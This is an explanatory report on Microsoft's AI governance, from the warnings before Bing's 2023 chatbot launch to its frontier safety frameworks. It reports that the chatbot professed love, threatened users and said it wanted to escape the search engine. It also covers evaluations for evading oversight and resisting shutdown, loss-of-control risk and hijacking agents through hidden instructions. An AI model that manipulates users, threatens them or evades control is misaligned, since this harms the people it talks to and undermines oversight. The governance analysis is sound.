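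Microsoft employees told the Times that ethicists and other staff had warned in several documents around spring 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI policies. Three people who worked on the chatbot said ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems.

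Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, replied that experts across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the training data. Both statements could be true if Microsoft gave only a few people access, but then some of the staff assessing the chatbot would have lacked information that Microsoft's own impact assessment form covers.

OpenAI also had doubts and warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI shared responsibility for the joint review, so its staff may have approved the launch with reservations, or the warning may have come from people outside the review.

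### What users found within days

Within about ten days of the launch, The New York Times published a long conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and the chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved Roose and told him he was not happily married. It also wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that the chatbot threatened other users or told them it was conscious.

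Microsoft found that in very long Bing chats, answers could become repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the tone it wanted, a problem it called "conversational drift". It responded by limiting conversations, at first to five exchanges, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. The limit was crude, but it took effect quickly and addressed the cause Microsoft had identified. It also made Bing less useful for people who needed longer conversations.

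Roose's conversation became alarming gradually, which is harder to test for than a harmful answer to a single question. A team that mainly checked separate answers could have missed it. Microsoft's list of measures covers harmful content and unsupported claims but does not mention a chatbot that pursues a relationship with its user. Google's reviewers had written down a closely related risk, emotional attachment, before Bard's release.

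Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing with the public. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios that February, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.9999^1,000), while a million public conversations would produce about 100. A limited preview is a sensible way to find such failures before everyone has access.

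Microsoft had already run smaller public tests. The Decoder reports that Microsoft tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia in November 2022, and Windows Central found that users there had complained of similar behaviour. When Semafor asked about the complaints, a spokesperson said that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 and had used what it learned. The spokesperson did not explain why the behaviour was still present in February 2023.

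After the launch, the remaining members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team recorded further concerns that users might rely on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes, or take it for a human because it used "I" and emojis. In March, the month Microsoft closed the team, Sam Schillace, a technology executive, emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems Microsoft could fix later.

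### The tests in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on governance, alleged that one of the Indian tests had bypassed the joint safety board. He told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, he said, and did nothing to stop Microsoft's wider release.

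Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this in the same article, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with approval from the board's predecessor.

Kokotajlo was partly relaying what others had told him, so his account was weak evidence on its own. It gained support in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. An employee stopped Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there before completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then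 a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft then reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam was summarising other reporting, so the timing of the admission is uncertain. It also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about it in advance, even if the directors did not.

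The same investigation describes a second disagreement over approvals. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. That account leaves unclear whether the panel was the joint board with Microsoft.

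If Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without approval, it put the model in front of users before a review that the companies agreed was needed, so the thresholds were probably not at fault. Like the Sensitive Uses review, the board depended on people bringing cases to it. By Kokotajlo's account, it also failed to act once it knew. The complaints from India were useful evidence of how the chatbot behaved with real users, and Microsoft had them about three months before Roose's conversation.

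## Whether rules tied to uses could catch frontier risks

A common criticism of the early rules is that companies attached them to applications and so left out severe risks that come from a model's capabilities. These *frontier risks* are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause or make easier, such as biological attacks, major cyberattacks, or people losing control of a model. The criticism could mean either that the text of the rules did not cover such harms, so a reviewer had no grounds to act, or that the text covered them but nobody had to look for them. Microsoft's documents from June 2022 are detailed enough to check. They covered most of these harms but relied on each product team to think of them.

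### What Microsoft asked about models

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) tells teams to describe the features of the whole system, "not the features of specific models that the system may use". This was sensible advice for most products of the time. Someone reviewing a hospital scheduling tool needs to know that it predicts how long patients will stay, but gains little from a separate description of each model inside it. But when a service consists of one language model and an interface, the model determines nearly everything a customer can do with it.

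Microsoft required teams with a platform technology to list only "one or a few examples" of intended uses. If these teams found it hard to name the specific groups of people affected, they could write something as general as "end user". Microsoft presumably wanted to spare them an endless list, but this meant that the products with the most possible uses could have the shortest descriptions of them.

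Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard did contain some requirements about models. Teams had to document what the inputs and outputs of each model in a system represented, and how far its results would hold beyond the data used to train and test it. They also had to publish the system's capabilities for customers. But these requirements concerned how well a product did what it was sold to do. A team could meet them for a language model without finding out whether the model could help someone plan an attack.

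### A text model run through the form

Suppose that in mid-2022 a Microsoft team wants to sell a general text model through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. The team's two examples of intended uses are office staff summarising long documents and a shop's marketing staff drafting product descriptions. The team writes "spammers" under the prompt about people who might deliberately misuse the system.

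Microsoft's process could have led a team to foresee a customer asking the model for help growing a dangerous virus. It told teams to list even outlandish uses and to think like a hacker, and the injury trigger for a Sensitive Use covered misuse. A team that listed this use would probably have had to report the product for central review. But the danger depended on what information the model could provide, and the team did not have to find that out. Engineers who had watched the model fail at simple arithmetic might reasonably have decided that it could not help a bioterrorist and answered that the injury trigger did not apply.

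A cyberattack fits the triggers less well because they describe harm to individual people. An attack that shut down a hospital would count as a risk of injury, but one that stole $50 million from a company might not meet any of the three triggers.

The tests in the Standard would not have helped much either. Teams had to predict how their system might fail and set acceptable error rates, but correct instructions for an attack would not count as an error. Most of the Standard's measurements covered how well a product did its intended job and whether it worked worse for some groups than for others, so they could not show that it was also good at tasks nobody wanted it to do.

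The second harm is theft of the model. Someone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without Microsoft's filters, monitoring or application form. The impact assessment had no question about such theft. Its questions on misuse covered hacking, but Microsoft's example was about tampering with nurses' shifts. The Standard's most relevant goal referred teams to the company's general security policy. That policy presumably protected model files much as it protected other valuable files, but the Standard did not call for stronger protection as a model became more capable.

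The team needed approval before development began, which should have helped reviewers catch risks of harm during training. But there was no model to test yet, so the reviewers had only a plan to assess. The Standard scheduled its evaluations for shortly before release and afterwards. If the team took a finished model from OpenAI, training was over before the assessment began.

Harm from internal use was also easy to miss. A team could list its own colleagues as users, but engineers who let an unreleased model write and run code on company servers to speed up their work might not have thought of this as a use of the product.

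Finally, further training could give the model a new ability, but it did not by itself require a new assessment, so the team could wait for the annual update. The Standard did require some tests to continue after release, but these tests repeated measurements the team had already chosen, such as the accuracy of summaries.

Microsoft was better prepared to respond once somebody noticed a problem. Every team needed a plan for "previously unknown failures", including how long it would take to restore an earlier version or switch off a feature everywhere. These measures are useful for a model on Microsoft's own servers, but they cannot take back instructions the model has already given to a customer or affect a stolen copy.

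### The case for the early rules

Severe risks were formally in scope at Microsoft, because the injury trigger covered mass casualties as well as single accidents. Once a case reached the Office of Responsible AI, its reviewers could set requirements beyond the Standard. A reviewer worried about pathogens in 2022 could have asked for tests by biologists, or recommended against the launch, without waiting for a new policy.

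Reviewing a project before development also has an advantage over testing a finished model. If a company discovers a dangerous ability after training, the model already exists and someone could steal it. A reviewer who reads a proposal to train a model on virology data can object before the model is trained.

The companies also looked beyond uses. Google's 2021 ruling covered large language models as a group, and Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds for their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that teams used the Responsible AI Standard when preparing documents for that board. The Standard, though based on uses, therefore contributed to a review that a model's capabilities could trigger.

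The rules also suited what the companies sold. Testing every photo tagger and captioning tool for the ability to build weapons would have cost a lot and found nothing. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft reports that experts from the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities, including evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down. They concluded that neither model was capable enough to do so. These were the best language models of early 2023, so the result suggests that the weaker models on sale in 2022 posed little danger of that kind. It is less informative about biological or cyber misuse, where a model can be dangerous without acting on its own.

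### What nobody had to measure

The early rules, as published, did not require anyone to measure a dangerous ability, or to stop when a model reached a certain level. Microsoft's triggers led to a review, but the text did not specify any test that a language model had to pass. Google's ruling on language models, as published, did not specify one either, and Microsoft and OpenAI kept their joint board's thresholds private.

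Some of the missing tests were still in preparation in October 2023, when Microsoft wrote that it was building its capacity to have independent experts test highly capable models it might train itself. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, including those related to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Microsoft had had its own AI Red Team to probe models since 2018, well before it had a published rule on which dangerous capabilities the team should look for.

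The early rules also relied heavily on foresight. In May 2023 Microsoft acknowledged that larger models had developed abilities that it and others had not predicted and could not observe in smaller ones. The company had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to a controlled group of users. Brainstorming possible misuses works reasonably well for a system whose functions the engineers chose, such as the hospital tool, but much less well when they discover the functions after training, because they cannot list a misuse that depends on an ability they do not expect.

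It is hard to know how much harm this gap caused. The problems users found in Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, such as threats and declarations of love, were not frontier risks, and a test for help with biological weapons would not have found them. The gap mattered more for the models that came later. No product in 2022 had reached a dangerous level, but this is only a partial defence, because a company needs its tests in place before a model reaches that level.

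### Thresholds for compute and capability

By May 2023 Microsoft was arguing that governments should license the most capable models. In *Governing AI*, it discusses two ways to decide which models would need a licence.

One option is to count the *compute*, or amount of calculation, used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate the total before training starts and can check it without knowing anything about weapons. But compute measures only the effort that goes into training, and developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations now takes 0.5 × 10^26, and the rule no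 longer covers it even though it is just as capable.

The other way is to define the capabilities themselves. Microsoft thought this approach would last longer but be "unquestionably more complex", since someone has to decide which capabilities matter for safety and how to test for them. It suggested starting with a compute threshold and turning it into a capability threshold "in short order".

Microsoft also proposed that licensed developers give advance notice of large training runs, assess their models for "dangerous or breakthrough capabilities", and have internal and external experts test them before release. Its own Standard, published 11 months earlier, had no requirement aimed at such capabilities. Microsoft wrote that US developers had so far held themselves to high safety standards, but that society should not rely on "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

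Other companies soon wrote their own capability-based rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company named a few dangerous abilities and linked them to tests and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include capability thresholds, which METR defines as points where an ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

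### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made voluntary commitments on frontier safety. Microsoft's own policy followed in February 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers three model abilities: helping someone develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks; and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds the abilities to escape human control and to manipulate people at scale.

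The procedure has five main steps:

1. *Screening.* Staff run general tests of reasoning, science and mathematics, software engineering, planning and similar skills. Microsoft treats strong results as early signs of the tracked abilities.
2. *Deeper assessment.* If a model performs at the frontier, specialists test it for the tracked abilities themselves.
3. *Rating.* Microsoft rates the risk from each ability as low, medium, high or critical.
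4. *Safeguards.* A model with a high or critical rating needs further safeguards, and Microsoft then tests it again to see whether the rating has fallen to medium or low.
5. *Decision.* Senior executives or their delegates decide whether to release the model. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it has committed to pausing development and deployment.

During the deeper assessment, testers have to try to bring out everything the model can do. They may train it further on the dangerous task, give it tools, or have several copies work together. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Microsoft asks its testers to assume the resources a realistic attacker would have.

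The 2026 framework addresses each of the four problems in the example of the text model, though it leaves some gaps:

| Harm | What Microsoft added | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological or cyber attack | Direct tests for these abilities, with a rating for each | The thresholds are in words, without numbers |
| Theft of the model | Encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated thefts for a high-risk model | Protection at this level is meant to stop "most cybercrime groups" and insiders, which may not be enough against a government; the measures for critical-risk models still need work |
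| Harm during training or internal use | Screening during and after training, with a chance to pause | Microsoft defines loss of control by what happens "when deployed", which may not cover internal use |
| A new ability after more training | Screening after later training stages and at least every six months | A small amount of extra training on another company's model may not set off the screening |

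The last gap comes from how Microsoft decides which models to screen. In 2025 it screened any model it expected to be at the frontier and any that took more than 10^26 operations to train, though it noted that this compute figure was an imperfect proxy for performance. In 2026 it switched to screening models covered by the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also screens a model if Microsoft trains it further using more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

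Because the law defines the rule's scope, Microsoft can't narrow it on its own as easily as it could narrow the voluntary principles. But a third of the original compute is a high threshold for extra training. A team could use 1 percent of the original compute to teach another company's model a great deal about virology without the compute rule requiring a screening. Other checks might still catch the project, since Microsoft applies its general AI rules to every model.

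A second change in 2026 made the framework, as written, less demanding. Microsoft promised in the first version to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but in the second it promises to do so only if something changes a released model's risk "materially". The simpler screening continues every six months. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft writes that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That could be true if the company had never repeated the deeper tests on a fixed schedule, but in that case it was doing less than it had promised in the first version.

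The ratings also leave room for judgment. Testers consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because withholding a freely available ability protects hardly anyone. But it also means Microsoft could rate a model as less risky because a competitor had released an equally dangerous one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company it assesses below 25 percent on how well it defines the level of risk it will tolerate, and criticises thresholds that depend on words such as "severe". Microsoft's reference to "significant capability uplift" has the same weakness. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results show significant help from a model, much as two reviewers at Google could disagree about a technology's "principal purpose".

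The evaluation also scores most companies near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they focus on categories chosen in advance. A list of dangerous abilities can therefore miss risks that nobody anticipated, as a list of prohibited uses can. In its 2026 version, Microsoft describes open-ended testing, incident monitoring and talks with outside experts as ways to find new risks. These methods are sensible, but like the brainstorming in the impact assessment, they work only if someone thinks to ask the right question.

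### The redesign of the Standard in 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework was one of several additions Microsoft made around its 2022 Standard. The company wrote separate requirements for generative AI in 2023, followed by guidance on features such as long-term memory and software agents. In 2026 it reorganised the Standard to bring these together. Microsoft reports that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version and reviewed over 100 existing and proposed laws.

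The new Standard treats models, platform services and applications as separate kinds of technology. A team with a general-purpose model therefore no longer has to describe it as a finished product with a few uses, which was the main difficulty in the API example. Another chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, including those for its own staff. This should bring more internal use under review.

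Microsoft also divides the requirements into two types. *Core requirements* apply to every model, platform or application. *Scenario requirements* apply only in particular cases, such as when a team develops a frontier model, an agent, or a chatbot that holds personal conversations. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or uses call for extra steps. A team with a frontier model then has to meet the expectations in the Frontier Governance Framework.

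Microsoft has also changed how projects enter the process. For generative AI products, employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. In 2022 a team had to judge whether its product could cause significant injury. That question is difficult, and a busy team might prefer to answer no. A factual question, such as whether the product can send emails without a person's approval, is easier to answer and for someone else to check. Microsoft has added quality checks on the answers but has not published how often the answers are wrong.

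Little has been published on how this works for an actual frontier model. Microsoft gives a short account of MAI-Thinking-1, its own general-purpose reasoning model. The team identified harmful content, cyber misuse and risks from agents as its main concerns, and a small group of customers tried the model before a public preview in August 2026. The account does not give the model's rating for any of the tracked abilities, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to a threshold.

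Google has adopted a similar combination. It conducts reviews under its AI Principles and also has Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now in its third version, which sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. The published version of the 2021 ruling on language models had no such levels.

### Why the companies kept use reviews

Microsoft kept its Sensitive Uses review when it added capability tests. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft describes the capabilities it tracks as risks that "warrant additional governance steps" on top of the programme that applies to all its AI. In its own framework, it writes that model assessments are necessary but "not sufficient", because many risks depend heavily on where and how people use the system.

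Suppose two banks buy the same language model. One uses it to draft letters to customers. The other uses it to rank loan applicants, and gives it examples from years in which the bank often refused people from certain neighbourhoods. The model would get the same scores at both banks on any test of biology, hacking or autonomy, but only the second bank risks discriminating against applicants. To find out whether it does discriminate, someone has to compare that bank's decisions for different groups.

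A low rating for dangerous abilities does not show that a model will treat loan applicants fairly. Microsoft's *Governing AI* used mortgage lending as an example of AI that existing law already covers, and added that developers can often identify and test for unfair effects only in a specific application. A stricter capability threshold would not solve the problem, because a bank can discriminate with a simple model as well as with a powerful one.

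Health advice raises a similar issue. Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that answers medical questions, went through a Sensitive Uses review before its release in 2026. The reviewers and the product team were concerned that people leave out important details. Someone who asks about a sore calf, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which can be a reason to suspect a blood clot. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. A model could answer every factual question about blood clots correctly and still give this person bad advice, so the reviewers had to study the conversation as well as the model's medical knowledge.

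In practice the two kinds of review have started to overlap. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because of what it could do on its own. The product team tested whether outsiders could hijack the agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The team also made the agent ask for the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. The agent's abilities led to the review, but the safeguard depended on its use in an office, where one wrong email can do real damage.
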